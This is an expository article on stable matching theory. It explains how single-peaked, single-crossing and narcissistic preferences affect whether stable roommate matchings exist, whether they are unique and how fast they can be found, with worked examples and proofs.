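# Single-peaked, single-crossing and narcissistic preferences in stable matching

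## What are stable matchings, and what do the three preference restrictions say?

A stable matching divides a group of agents into pairs so that no two of them would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Applications include matching students with tutors, coworkers in two-person offices, and kidney donors with recipients. In general, a stable matching may not exist, there may be several, and the standard methods for finding one take time that grows with the square of the number of agents. Single-peaked, single-crossing and narcissistic preferences are three assumptions about how agents rank each other. The first two come from the theory of voting and taxation. Certain combinations of the three remove or reduce these difficulties.

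Each agent ranks the possible partners from best to worst, and the list of all these rankings is the *preference profile*. For now, every agent ranks every possible partner, and nobody is indifferent between two of them (ties and unacceptable partners come later). A *matching* divides the agents into disjoint pairs, possibly leaving some single, and M(x) denotes the partner of agent x in the matching M. Two agents x and y who are not partners form a *blocking pair* if x strictly prefers y to M(x) and y strictly prefers x to M(y), where being single counts as worse than any partner. Both agents in a blocking pair would gain by leaving the matching to be with each other. A matching is *stable* if it has no blocking pair.

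The problem has two versions. In a *two-sided market*, there are n agents on each side, and each pair has one agent from each side. Mathematicians usually describe this as marriages between n men and n women. In the *roommates problem*, there is a single pool of n agents, where n is even, and any two can pair.

### Two-sided markets and the Gale-Shapley procedure

Gale and Shapley (2013, first published in 1962) proved in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* that a two-sided market always has a stable matching, by giving a procedure that finds one. As an example, three students, Ana, Ben and Cal, are to be matched with three tutors, Xia, Yusuf and Zoe, who each have time for one student.

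| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Xia | Zoe | Yusuf |
| Ben | Xia | Yusuf | Zoe |
| Cal | Zoe | Xia | Yusuf |
| Xia | Ben | Cal | Ana |
| Yusuf | Cal | Ana | Ben |
| Zoe | Ana | Ben | Cal |

Let the students do the proposing.

1. Ana and Ben both propose to Xia, and Cal proposes to Zoe. Xia prefers Ben, so she turns Ana down. She does not accept Ben yet; she only holds on to him in case someone better turns up. Zoe holds Cal in the same way.
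2. Ana goes to her second choice, Zoe. Zoe prefers Ana to Cal, so she now holds Ana and lets Cal go.
3. Cal goes to his second choice, Xia, who prefers Ben and says no.
4. Cal goes to Yusuf, who has had no proposal so far and takes him. Every tutor now holds a student, and the procedure stops with Ben and Xia, Ana and Zoe, Cal and Yusuf.

The resulting matching is stable. Cal would rather be with Zoe or Xia, but he has already proposed to both, and each turned him down for someone she likes better. A tutor only switches to a student she prefers, so neither can want him back at the end. The same argument covers any student in any market. The procedure must stop because no student proposes to the same tutor twice. Gale and Shapley show that it takes at most n² − 2n + 2 rounds, which is five for n = 3. Each student lists n tutors, so the n students make at most n² proposals in total. The running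 time is therefore of order n², and doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples it.

This market has only one stable matching. Ben and Xia are each other's first choice, so they would block any matching that separated them. Ana and Zoe are then each other's first choice among those who remain, so they must be matched too. If Ana instead ranked Xia, Yusuf, Zoe and Ben ranked Yusuf, Zoe, Xia, with the other rows unchanged, the market would be Gale and Shapley's first example with the names altered, which has three stable matchings. In one, every student gets a first choice and every tutor a last choice. In another, every tutor gets a first choice and every student a last choice. In the third, everybody gets a second choice.

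When a market has several stable matchings, the outcome depends on which side proposes. Gale and Shapley also proved that each proposer does at least as well under their procedure as under any other stable matching. If the tutors propose instead, they get their best stable outcome. Running the procedure from each side gives the same matching exactly when the market has only one stable matching, which makes this a convenient test for uniqueness.

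### Roommates

In the roommates problem the guarantee disappears, and four agents are enough to show it. The following example goes back to Gale and Shapley, and Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Roommates with Narcissistic, Single-Peaked, and Single-Crossing Preferences*, use a version of it:

- agent 1 ranks 2, 3, 4
- agent 2 ranks 3, 1, 4
- agent 3 ranks 1, 2, 4

Agent 4's ranking can be anything. No agent can be single in a stable matching here, because two single agents would prefer each other to being alone. That leaves three matchings, and in each one the agent matched with 4 forms a blocking pair with one of the other two. If 1 is with 2 and 3 is with 4, then 2 and 3 block, because agent 2 prefers 3 to 1 and agent 3 prefers anyone to 4. If 1 is with 3 and 2 is with 4, then 1 and 2 block. If 2 is with 3 and 1 is with 4, then 1 and 3 block.

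So a stable matching may not exist for roommates, and for two decades nobody knew how to check quickly whether one does. Donald Knuth asked for an efficient method and suggested that the problem might be NP-complete, meaning that it would be among the problems with no known fast general method. Irving (1985), in *An Efficient Algorithm for the “Stable Roommates” Problem*, gave an efficient algorithm with two phases. The first is a round of proposals much like Gale and Shapley's, except that everyone both makes and receives them. If everybody turns some agent down, no stable matching exists. (This is what happens to agent 4 above.) Otherwise each agent y holds a proposal from some x. Irving showed that y cannot end up with anyone worse than x in a stable matching, so the algorithm deletes everyone below x from y's list, and y from theirs. The second phase looks for a ring of agents in which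 the second name on each agent's list is the first name on the next agent's list, and moves all of them to their second names at once. Irving proved that if a stable matching exists before this step, at least one remains after it. The step repeats until some list is empty, which means that no stable matching exists, or every list has one name left, and those names form a stable matching. There are fewer than n² entries to delete, and the whole algorithm runs in time of order n².

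Irving ran the algorithm on random rankings to see how often a stable matching exists. About 96 per cent of the instances with four people had one, compared with 69 per cent of those with ninety. The share fell fairly steadily as the groups grew, and Irving could not tell whether it would level off above zero. Real rankings are rarely random, though, and the three restrictions describe patterns they can have.

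### The restrictions

In social choice theory, voters and alternatives are separate. In the roommates problem the agents are both, so it helps to let each agent's preference list include the agent itself. An agent's position in its own list doesn't affect which matchings are stable, since nobody can be their own roommate, but it does affect whether a preference profile fits the definitions below.

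Preferences are *single-peaked* if there is one left-to-right ordering of the possible partners, the *axis*, on which every agent's liking falls steadily on both sides of that agent's favourite. All agents must share the axis, but each can have a different favourite. Room temperature is the natural example. Suppose agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 like their rooms at 18, 20, 22 and 24 degrees, and each wants a roommate with similar tastes. Agent 2 minds cold much more than heat, and agent 3 is the opposite. Then the rankings might be:

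- agent 1: 1, 2, 3, 4
- agent 2: 2, 3, 4, 1
- agent 3: 3, 2, 1, 4
- agent 4: 4, 3, 2, 1

A list is single-peaked on the axis 1, 2, 3, 4 if, as we read it from the top, the names so far always form an unbroken stretch of the axis. Agent 2's list passes this test, since the names so far are 2, then 2–3, then 2–4, then everyone. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, prove that this test is equivalent to the definition. They also prove that it is equivalent to no agent having a "valley", meaning three partners in order along the axis with the middle one ranked below both of the others. So in a single-peaked profile, the middle one of any three partners on the axis is never anyone's worst of the three. If each of three partners is the worst of the three for some agent, the profile is not single-peaked on any axis.

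*Single-crossing* preferences put the order on the agents doing the ranking. The agents can stand in a line such that, for any two possible partners x and y, the preference between them switches at most once as one walks along the line. Everyone up to some point prefers x, and everyone after it prefers y. (Or the whole line agrees.) The switch may come at a different point for each pair. The standard illustration is income. Suppose agent 1 earns the least and agent 4 the most. Agent 1 is also a thrifty flatmate, agent 4 spends freely on the flat, agent 2 is somewhere in between, and agent 3 snores so badly that everyone, agent 3 included, puts 3 last. The low earners lean towards thrift and the high earners towards comfort:

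- agent 1: 1, 2, 4, 3
- agent 2: 1, 4, 2, 3
- agent 3: 4, 1, 2, 3
- agent 4: 4, 2, 1, 3

The first two agents prefer 1 to 4, and the last two prefer 4 to 1. Only agent 4 prefers 2 to 1, and only agent 1 prefers 2 to 4. Nobody prefers agent 3 to anyone. So the preference between any two options switches at most once from agent 1 to agent 4, as single-crossing requires. Such patterns arise whenever agents differ in a single respect, such as income or age, and the appeal of one option relative to another rises or falls steadily with it.

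The two conditions sound similar, since both arrange something in a line, but neither implies the other. Bredereck and colleagues give a four-agent profile for each direction. The first is single-peaked on the axis 3, 1, 2, 4:

- agent 1: 1, 2, 3, 4
- agent 2: 2, 1, 3, 4
- agent 3: 1, 2, 4, 3
- agent 4: 2, 1, 4, 3

Agents 1 and 3 prefer 1 to 2, while agents 2 and 4 prefer 2 to 1. For that preference to switch only once, agents 1 and 3 must stand together at one end of the line. But agents 1 and 2 prefer 3 to 4, and the other two disagree, so agents 1 and 2 must also stand together at one end. No line of four does both, and the profile is not single-crossing. (The temperature profile fails in exactly the same way, on the pairs {1, 4} and {2, 3}.)

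In the second profile, agents 1 and 2 rank 1, 2, 3, 4, and agents 3 and 4 rank 1, 4, 3, 2. There are only two different rankings, so any line that keeps agents with the same ranking together is single-crossing. But the profile is not single-peaked, because no axis works. Among partners 2, 3 and 4, some agents rank 4 last and others rank 2 last, so 3 must lie between them. If 1 is on the same side of 3 as 2, then 3 lies between 1 and 4, and agent 3, who prefers both to partner 3, has a valley. If 1 is on the same side as 4, then 3 lies between 1 and 2, and agent 1 has a valley for the same reason. The income profile is not single-peaked either, because each of partners 1, 2 and 4 is the worst of the three for some agent, so none can lie between the other two.

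The third restriction is the simplest. Preferences are *narcissistic* if every agent ranks itself above everyone else, as if the ideal partner were a copy of itself. The temperature profile is narcissistic, and the income profile is not, because agents 2 and 3 put someone else first. Taken alone, narcissism does nothing for stability. Any roommates profile can become narcissistic if each agent moves its own name to the top of its list, and no blocking pair appears or disappears when this happens. Do it to the four-agent example with no stable matching (giving agent 4 the ranking 4, 3, 2, 1) and the result is:

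- agent 1: 1, 2, 3, 4
- agent 2: 2, 3, 1, 4
- agent 3: 3, 1, 2, 4
- agent 4: 4, 3, 2, 1

This profile is narcissistic but has no stable matching. It is not single-peaked, because each of agents 1, 2 and 3 is ranked last among the three by one of them.

Narcissism matters in combination with the other restrictions. For example, a complete profile that is narcissistic and single-crossing is also single-peaked, with the line of agents serving as the axis. Bredereck and colleagues prove this even when there are ties. Suppose agent i's preferences had a valley, meaning that j, k and l stand in that order along the line and i prefers both j and l to k. Agent j prefers itself to k, and agent k prefers itself to j, so by single-crossing every agent who prefers j to k, including i, stands to the left of k. Likewise, every agent who prefers l to k, including i, stands to the right of k, which is a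 contradiction. The converse is false, as the temperature profile shows.

There is also a stricter, geometric condition. Preferences are *one-dimensional Euclidean* if agents are points on a line and rank others by distance from an ideal point. The ideal point need not be the agent's own position, since someone might want a roommate a little warmer-blooded than themselves, but when it is, the preferences are automatically narcissistic. Let the four agents have ideal temperatures of 17, 19, 20 and 24 degrees, and suppose that this time cold and heat bother everyone equally:

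- agent 1: 1, 2, 3, 4
- agent 2: 2, 3, 1, 4
- agent 3: 3, 2, 1, 4
- agent 4: 4, 3, 2, 1

Agent 3, for instance, is one degree from agent 2, three from agent 1 and four from agent 4. Every one-dimensional Euclidean profile is single-peaked, because the partners within a given distance of a point always form an unbroken stretch of the line. It is also single-crossing, because an agent's preference between x and y depends only on which side of their midpoint the agent's ideal lies. But a profile can be both single-peaked and single-crossing without being Euclidean. Elkind and colleagues give a counterexample with three voters and six alternatives. Each voter's ranking forces certain midpoints to lie to the left of others, and adding the three resulting inequalities makes the sum of all six positions smaller than itself, which is impossible.

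### Where the restrictions come from

These restrictions were first developed for problems other than matching. The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948, in a paper about committees whose members each have a definite ranking of the motions. *Duncan Black*, a set of university slides by Vlek on that paper, describes how Black treated single-peaked preferences as the first case and all others as the second. Kenneth Arrow independently arrived at the same condition in 1951. The Euclidean version comes from psychology, where Clyde Coombs used it from 1950 to place people and the things they judge on a common scale. Single-crossing preferences come from the economics of income tax, particularly work by James Mirrlees in 1971 and Kevin Roberts in 1977. If a voter prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one because the benefits it pays for are worth more to them than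 the tax, then voters with lower incomes should agree.

These conditions are well known because they rule out majority cycles. Suppose three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab, from best to worst. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so whichever alternative the group picks, a majority prefers another. Single-peakedness makes this impossible when the number of voters is odd. Suppose b is the middle alternative on the axis and majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so some voter prefers both c to a and a to b. That voter ranks b below both of its neighbours, which single-peakedness forbids. Single-crossing preferences have an even stronger property. When the number of voters is odd, the majority ranks every pair of alternatives the same way as the voter in the middle of the line.

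In the narcissistic version of the profile with no stable matching, the first three agents rank themselves and each other 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2. This is the majority cycle with numbers in place of letters. This similarity gives some hope that conditions that prevent majority cycles will also help with stable matching, but only some, because stability depends on what pairs of agents can do, not on majorities.

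Three questions arise for each restriction, alone and in combination with the others. The first is whether a roommates problem with these preferences always has a stable matching. Gale and Shapley proved that two-sided markets have one whatever the preferences, but whether a roommates problem has one depends on the rankings. The second is whether the stable matching is unique. This matters in both two-sided markets and roommates problems, because when there are several stable matchings someone has to choose between them, and the choice favours some agents over others. John Bartholdi and Michael Trick proved that roommates whose preferences are narcissistic and single-peaked always have exactly one. The third is how quickly a stable matching can be found. The lists in a profile hold about n² entries, so an algorithm that reads all of them cannot take much less time than Irving's. A much faster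 algorithm would have to use the structure of the preferences to leave most of the lists unread.

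## Why do narcissistic single-peaked preferences give exactly one stable matching?

Bartholdi and Trick proved in *Stable matching with preferences derived from a psychological model* (1986) that a roommates problem with narcissistic and single-peaked preferences always has exactly one stable matching. They assume an even number n of agents, each of whom ranks all the others without ties. Their proof builds the matching one pair at a time, so it also gives an algorithm for finding that matching. According to Chen's *Computational Complexity of Stable Marriage and Stable Roommates and Their Variants* (2019), this algorithm takes time proportional to n, compared with n² for Irving's algorithm.

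In Bartholdi and Trick's model, agents can't stay single, so an agent who ranks itself first is only expressing a taste for partners like itself. In many other models of the roommates problem, an agent may stay single, and its own place in its list marks the point below which it would rather be alone. Bade (2025) reads the lists this way in *Roommates with Convex Preferences*. On that reading, narcissistic agents would all prefer being alone to having any partner, and the only stable matching would leave everyone single.

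### Two neighbours who choose each other

Suppose the agents are numbered 1 to n from left to right along the axis. Because preferences are narcissistic, agent i ranks itself first. Because they are also single-peaked, i prefers the closer of any two agents on the same side of it, so it ranks i + 1 above everyone further right and i − 1 above everyone further left. Its favourite among the other agents is therefore one of its immediate neighbours.

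Suppose every agent points at its favourite. Agent 1 points right because nobody is on its left, and agent n points left because nobody is on its right. Going along the line from agent 1, there must be a first agent who points left. The agent just before it points right, so the two point at each other. They are a *mutual top pair*, meaning two agents who are each other's first choice among the agents still available.

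After these two are matched and removed, everyone else's preferences are still narcissistic, since each remaining agent is still at the top of its own list. They are also still single-peaked on what is left of the axis, because a valley in a shortened list would have been a valley in the full list. Elkind and colleagues call a property *hereditary* if it survives every deletion of voters and alternatives. Single-peakedness is hereditary, but they point out that some natural properties are not. For example, four voters can have an alternative that no majority wants to replace, yet have a majority cycle when one of them leaves. The rest of the proof depends on single-peakedness being hereditary, because the remaining n − 2 agents must then contain a mutual top pair of their own, which can be matched and removed in the same way. After n/2 rounds everyone has a partner.

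The resulting matching is stable. If agent x prefers z to its partner, then z must have left in an earlier round, because x got its favourite among the agents still available. But z left with its favourite from a group that included x, so z prefers its partner to x, and the two don't block the matching.

### Why no other matching is stable

Let x and y be a mutual top pair in the full group. They block any matching that separates them, since each is the other's first choice. So every stable matching contains the pair {x, y}.

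Take any stable matching and set that pair aside. The remaining pairs must be a stable matching of the remaining n − 2 agents, because two agents who blocked there would block in the full group too. Those n − 2 agents also have a mutual top pair, and by the same reasoning the stable matching must contain it. Continuing in this way fixes every pair in turn, so there is only one stable matching, the one that the procedure finds. (The students and tutors Ben and Xia, and then Ana and Zoe, settled their market in just this way.)

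Sometimes a group has several mutual top pairs at once. The order in which they leave doesn't matter, because two agents who are each other's favourites remain so when other agents leave.

The proof also shows that pairs in the stable matching never cross on the axis. When two agents pair up, they are neighbours among those still present, so everyone who originally stood between them has already left, paired with someone else who stood there. Two pairs can therefore sit side by side or one inside the other, like brackets in a formula. Six agents can be paired up in 15 ways, only five of which have no crossings. For ten agents, 42 of the 945 ways have no crossings.

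The group can reach this matching without anyone running the procedure. Suppose the agents start from an arbitrary matching and, as long as blocking pairs exist, a random one forms, with its members leaving their current partners. If the mutual top pair of the full group is not already together, it is a blocking pair, and once it forms neither member will ever leave. The same then holds for the mutual top pair of the remaining agents, and so on. So from any matching, some sequence of at most n/2 moves leads to the stable one. If every blocking pair has some chance of being next, the group will eventually reach the stable matching with probability one, although it may take more than n/2 moves. Chung (2000), in *On the existence of stable roommate matchings*, proved this kind of convergence for a different class of roommates problems, which may have several stable matchings.

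### Six runners on a road

Six people live along a straight road, at kilometres 0, 2, 3, 7, 8.5 and 13, and each wants a running partner who lives as close as possible. Their preferences are one-dimensional Euclidean, and each person's ideal point is their own position, so the preferences are narcissistic and single-peaked.

| Agent | Position | The others, nearest first (distance in km) |
|---|---|---|
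| A | 0 | B (2), C (3), D (7), E (8.5), F (13) |
| B | 2 | C (1), A (2), D (5), E (6.5), F (11) |
| C | 3 | B (1), A (3), D (4), E (5.5), F (10) |
| D | 7 | E (1.5), C (4), B (5), F (6), A (7) |
| E | 8.5 | D (1.5), F (4.5), C (5.5), B (6.5), A (8.5) |
| F | 13 | E (4.5), D (6), C (10), B (11), A (13) |

Agents A and B point right, C points left, D points right, and E and F point left. The mutual top pairs are BC and DE. Once those four are matched, only A and F remain, so they have to run together although they live at opposite ends of the road. The stable matching is BC, DE, AF.

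A and F each have their last choice and would switch to any of the other four. But B, C, D and E all have their first choice, so none of them will switch.

The partners in this matching live 1, 1.5 and 13 kilometres apart, a total of 15.5 kilometres. The matching AB, CD, EF has a total of 2 + 4 + 4.5 = 10.5 kilometres, which is the smallest possible. An odd number of people live to the left of the stretch between A and B, so at least one pair must straddle it, and the same is true of the stretches between C and D and between E and F. Those three stretches add up to 10.5 kilometres.

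AB, CD, EF also looks better by rank. It gives two people their first choice, three their second and C a third choice, whereas the stable matching gives four people their first choice and two their fifth. But AB, CD, EF would not last, because B would rather run with C than with A, and C would rather run with B than with D. D and E also prefer each other to their partners in this matching.

Although the stable matching's total of 15.5 is not the shortest possible, no rearrangement can make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Bade notes that this is true of every stable matching. If a rearrangement gives an agent a better partner, that partner must be worse off, because if both gained, they would have blocked the original matching. Here, the matching with the shorter total gives A and F better partners but B, C, D and E worse ones.

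Even when there is only one stable matching, a small change can alter it a lot. Suppose B moves 600 metres down the road towards A, from 2 to 1.4. B is now 1.4 kilometres from A and 1.6 from C, so A and B are a mutual top pair. D and E still pair up, and C has to go with F, ten kilometres away, so four of the six people have new partners.

### Single-crossing preferences

The theorem also covers narcissistic single-crossing preferences, because they are always single-peaked with the line of agents as the axis (section 1). The mutual-top-pair argument therefore applies unchanged, so there is exactly one stable matching.

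The single-crossing version is therefore a special case of Bartholdi and Trick's theorem. The theorem also covers preferences such as the temperature profile in section 1, which is narcissistic and single-peaked but not single-crossing. The special case is still useful in practice, because it is sometimes easier to argue that people differ in one respect, such as age or income, than to say how each of them would order all possible partners.

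Narcissism is doing much of the work here. Without it, a single-crossing profile need not be single-peaked at all, as the income profile showed.

### Which property does the work?

The proof uses the axis only to find a mutual top pair, and then another among the agents who remain. It would work equally well if such pairs existed for any other reason. The economist José Alcalde identified this condition in the 1990s and named it *α-reducibility*. In the setting of this section, a profile is α-reducible if every subgroup of two or more agents contains two agents who are each other's first choice within the subgroup.

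Mutual top pairs can also arise for a different reason, when the two members of each possible pair agree on how good their pairing is. Suppose every possible pair has a number, no two pairs have the same number, and each person cares only about being in a pair with as high a number as possible. Then in any subgroup, the pair with the highest number is a mutual top pair. Economists call this assumption symmetric utilities, and *When do stable roommate matchings exist?* (Gudmundsson, 2014) compares it with other conditions that guarantee a stable matching. The six runners satisfy it, with nearness as the number.

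Narcissistic single-peaked preferences need not satisfy this condition, though. In the temperature profile, agent 1 prefers 2 to 3, so the pair {1, 2} would need a higher number than {1, 3}. Agent 3 prefers 1 to 4, so {1, 3} would need a higher number than {3, 4}. Agent 4 prefers 3 to 2, so {3, 4} would need a higher number than {2, 4}, and agent 2 prefers 4 to 1, so {2, 4} would need a higher number than {1, 2}. Together, these would require {1, 2} to have a higher number than itself, which is impossible. The profile still has a mutual top pair in every subgroup, and its only stable matching pairs 2 with 3 and 1 with 4.

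A weaker version of single-peakedness is also enough. Preferences are *worst-restricted* if, among any three possible partners, there is at least one that nobody ranks last of the three. Every single-peaked profile has this property, since nobody ranks the middle one of three partners on the axis last. Bredereck and colleagues remark in their conclusion that, for preferences without ties, narcissism and worst-restriction are enough to guarantee exactly one stable matching.

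Suppose some subgroup had no mutual top pair, and let everyone in it point at their favourite within the subgroup. If we follow the pointing from agent to agent, we must eventually return to someone already visited, so some of the agents form a circle in which each points at the next. The circle has at least three members, because no two agents point at each other. Let p, q and r be any three consecutive members.

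1. Agent p ranks itself first and q above r, so r is the worst of the three for p.
2. Agent q ranks itself first and r above p, so p is the worst of the three for q.
3. By worst-restriction, q is therefore not the worst of the three for anybody.

This holds all the way round the circle, so no agent ranks any member of the circle below both of its neighbours. But every agent must rank their least favourite member of the circle below both of its neighbours. This is a contradiction, so every subgroup has a mutual top pair.

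Worst-restriction covers cases that have no axis. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 live in three villages, and agent 4 lives in a town at the junction of the only roads between them. The villages are two, one and three kilometres from the town respectively, and everyone ranks the others by distance along the roads:

- agent 1: 1, 4, 2, 3
- agent 2: 2, 4, 1, 3
- agent 3: 3, 4, 2, 1
- agent 4: 4, 2, 1, 3

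In every three agents that include agent 4, nobody ranks 4 worst, and among 1, 2 and 3, nobody ranks 2 worst. So the profile is worst-restricted, but it isn't single-peaked. Among 1, 2 and 3, agent 1 ranks 3 last and agent 3 ranks 1 last, so on any axis 2 would have to lie between 1 and 3. By similar comparisons, 4 would have to lie between 1 and 2 and also between 2 and 3, which would put it on both sides of 2. The profile still has a unique stable matching, which pairs 2 with 4, because they are a mutual top pair, and 1 with 3.

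### Is there a full characterisation?

Worst-restriction is sufficient but not necessary. In the following profile each of partners 1, 2 and 3 is the worst of the three for somebody:

- agent 1: 1, 2, 3, 4
- agent 2: 2, 1, 3, 4
- agent 3: 3, 1, 2, 4
- agent 4: 4, 2, 3, 1

Yet every subgroup has a mutual top pair. Agents 1 and 2 form one whenever both are present, and if one of them is missing, the other forms one with 3. Worst-restriction fails because of how agent 4 ranks agent 1, which doesn't affect whether 1, 2 and 3 want each other. Worst-restriction limits how everyone ranks any three partners, while α-reducibility concerns only how the members of a subgroup rank each other.

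A roommates profile with strict, complete preferences has exactly one stable matching in every subgroup if and only if it is α-reducible. In a subgroup with an odd number of agents, one agent stays single. The "if" direction follows from applying the earlier argument to each subgroup.

For the "only if" part, suppose a profile is not α-reducible, and take a smallest subgroup with no mutual top pair. As before, some of its members form a circle of at least three, each pointing at the next. The circle has no mutual top pair either, so it must be the whole subgroup. If any one member leaves, the remaining group is smaller, so it does have a mutual top pair. Everyone in it still points at the next member, except the agent who was pointing at the one who left. That agent must be in the new pair, and its partner must be the agent who points at it, the one just behind it in the circle. Since this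 holds whichever member leaves, everyone in the circle has the next member as first choice and the previous member as second choice.

If the circle has an even number of members, there are two ways to split it into neighbouring pairs, and both are stable. In each, half of the agents have their first choice, and the others would leave their partners only for agents in that half. If the number is odd, every matching leaves at least one agent without a neighbour as its partner. The agent just behind it in the circle ranks it first, and it would accept, so the two block the matching. The circle therefore has either two stable matchings or none.

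Clark had already proved the corresponding result for two-sided markets in *The Uniqueness of Stable Matchings* (2006). There too, a population and all of its subpopulations each have a unique stable matching if and only if the population is α-reducible.

Chung calls a circle of agents a ring if each of them prefers the next to the previous, and proved that a stable matching exists whenever no ring has an odd number of members, even when agents are indifferent between some partners. This condition doesn't guarantee that the stable matching is unique. Suppose four agents in a circle each rank the next one first, the previous one second and the one opposite last. They have no odd rings but two stable matchings, and each matching gives a different half of the group their first choices.

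The full group can have a unique stable matching even if some subgroups do not. Suppose agents 5 and 6 join the four agents from section 1, who have no stable matching. Agents 1 and 5 rank each other first, and the other rankings stay as they were, with the newcomers at the bottom. Then 1 is matched with 5. Among the remaining agents, 2 and 3 are each other's first choice, so they are matched, which leaves 4 with 6. The six agents therefore have exactly one stable matching, although the original four have none.

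This less demanding version has an exact criterion in two-sided markets. Gutin, Neary and Yeo (2023), in *Unique stable matchings*, reduce the market to a smaller one with the same stable matchings and show that the stable matching is unique exactly when the preferences in the smaller market contain no cycles. Their theorem does not cover the roommates problem.

Conditions such as single-peakedness have an advantage over these criteria because people can often judge from the subject matter whether they are plausible. For example, it is much easier to explain why tastes in room temperature should be single-peaked than why every subgroup should contain a mutual top pair. Bredereck and colleagues leave open how far their result for worst-restricted preferences extends to rankings with ties.

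## How fast can a stable matching be found when preferences are structured?

The Gale-Shapley procedure often leaves most of the agents' lists unread. With random rankings, it needs only about n log n proposals on average, or several thousand out of a possible million when each side has a thousand agents. In 1976, Knuth asked whether a method that could look up any entry directly, without reading the whole input, could beat Gale-Shapley's worst case of order n².

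For arbitrary rankings, an algorithm essentially cannot find a stable matching with fewer than order n² questions about the preferences. Ng and Hirschberg proved this for algorithms that may ask who is at place k in an agent's list, or at what place an agent ranks somebody. *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* (Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues, 2014) extended the result to yes/no questions of any kind about the preferences on either side, and to randomized algorithms. Checking whether a proposed matching is stable also takes order n² such questions.

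The proof uses a known result about communication. If Alice and Bob each hold a subset of the same N items, they must exchange order N bits in the worst case to find out whether the subsets overlap, even if they can toss coins. This problem can be turned into checking whether a matching is stable. Suppose there are n students and n tutors, each matched with a spare partner who ranks them first. The spares already have their first choice, so only an original student and an original tutor can block. Alice decides which tutors each student prefers to their current partner, and Bob decides which students each tutor prefers to theirs. Each has then picked a subset of the n² student-tutor pairs, and the matching is stable exactly when the two subsets don't overlap. Any method of checking stability must therefore extract order n² bits from the rankings in the worst case.

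The lower bound on finding a stable matching also holds for roommates, but it doesn't settle whether deciding if one exists is easier. Gusfield and Irving posed this question in 1989. Rosenbaum (2025), in *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Stable Roommates Solvability*, proved that deciding also takes at least order n² yes/no questions. In the proof, the agents can contain many possible copies of the four-agent example from section 1, which has no stable matching. A copy appears exactly where Alice's and Bob's subsets overlap, so deciding whether a stable matching exists would tell them whether their subsets overlap. A small gap remains between the lower and upper bounds in both settings. Naming one agent takes about log n yes/no answers, so Irving's algorithm and the Gale-Shapley procedure use order n² log n of them, and nobody has shown whether the extra log n factor is necessary.

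These bounds apply to arbitrary rankings. Structure can help only if the stable matching depends on a small part of the lists and an algorithm can identify that part in advance.

### A profile that slows the procedure down

Bartholdi and Trick claimed the linear running time that Chen gives for narcissistic single-peaked preferences (section 2). Chen calls it "sublinear" because the input has about n² entries and the algorithm would read only about n of them. Bartholdi and Trick argued that when a mutual top pair leaves, at most two other agents lose their favourite. This is correct because favourites are always immediate neighbours (section 2), so only the agents on either side of the gap can be affected. There are n/2 pairs, so the algorithm makes at most n updates.

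Bredereck and colleagues objected that a single update can take a long time. If an agent's list is all there is to go on, finding its new favourite means reading down the list past everybody who has already left. They built a profile in which this happens again and again. For six agents it is:

- agent 1: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6
- agent 2: 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 6
- agent 3: 3, 4, 2, 5, 1, 6
- agent 4: 4, 3, 5, 2, 6, 1
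- agent 5: 5, 4, 3, 2, 6, 1
- agent 6: 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1

The profile is narcissistic, single-peaked and single-crossing on the line 1 to 6. Agents 1 and 6 are the outermost pair, 2 and 5 come next, and 3 and 4 are in the middle. Each agent ranks everyone between itself and the other member of its pair first, then that other member, then everyone further out. The stable matching is therefore nested, pairing 3 with 4, 2 with 5, and 1 with 6.

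At the start, each agent reads one entry after its own name. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each point to their neighbour on the right, and agents 4, 5 and 6 to their neighbour on the left, so 3 and 4 are the only mutual top pair. When they leave, agents 2 and 5 need new favourites. Agent 2 had stopped at 3, so it reads 4, who has also gone, and then 5. Agent 5 likewise reads 3 and then 2. When this pair leaves, agent 1 reads 3, 4 and 5, all gone, and then 6. Agent 6 also reads four entries to reach 1.

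| Round | Pair matched | Entries read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 6 (one by each agent) |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | 4 (two each by 2 and 5) |
| 3 | 1 and 6 | 8 (four each by 1 and 6) |

That makes 18 entries. In the same kind of profile with n agents, two agents each read 2(r − 1) entries in every round r after the first, and the total is exactly n²/2. A thousand agents would read 500,000 entries to make 500 pairs.

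The running time is quadratic if each agent finds its next favourite by reading down its list, and Bredereck and colleagues point out that this is true even when the axis is known. But their example covers only one way of carrying out the updates and doesn't rule out a faster one.

### Linear time, if the axis is put to use

In the example, agent 1 did not need to read past agents 3, 4 and 5. Once they had left, its favourite could only be its nearest remaining neighbour on the right, agent 6. In general, one comparison between an agent's two remaining neighbours is enough to find its favourite. If the axis is known and checking whether x prefers a to b takes constant time, the following procedure, which keeps each remaining agent's current left and right neighbours in a linked list, takes linear time.

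1. For each agent except the two at the ends, compare the left neighbour with the right one. This takes n − 2 comparisons and gives everyone's favourite. Go along the line once and put every mutual top pair on a waiting list.
2. Take a pair x, y off the waiting list, with x on the left, and match them. Let p be the left neighbour of x and q the right neighbour of y. Record p and q as each other's neighbours.
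3. If p's favourite was x, compare p's left neighbour with q to find the new one. Do the same for q if its favourite was y. Nobody else's favourite has changed.
4. Any new mutual top pair must include p or q, so look at those two only, and add any such pair to the waiting list. Go back to step 2 until everyone has a partner.

Each pair that leaves requires at most two comparisons and a fixed number of other steps. It requires less work if the pair was at the end of the line, because then p or q doesn't exist. There are n/2 pairs, so the procedure makes fewer than 2n comparisons and takes time proportional to n.

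Whether a comparison takes constant time depends on how the preferences are stored. If the agents are the runners from section 2, whose positions on the road are known, a comparison only requires comparing two distances. With a table of every agent's rank in every list, it takes two look-ups. Working out a single rank from comparisons, however, can take n − 1 of them, as *Competitive Query Minimization for Stable Matching with One-Sided Uncertainty* (2024) points out.

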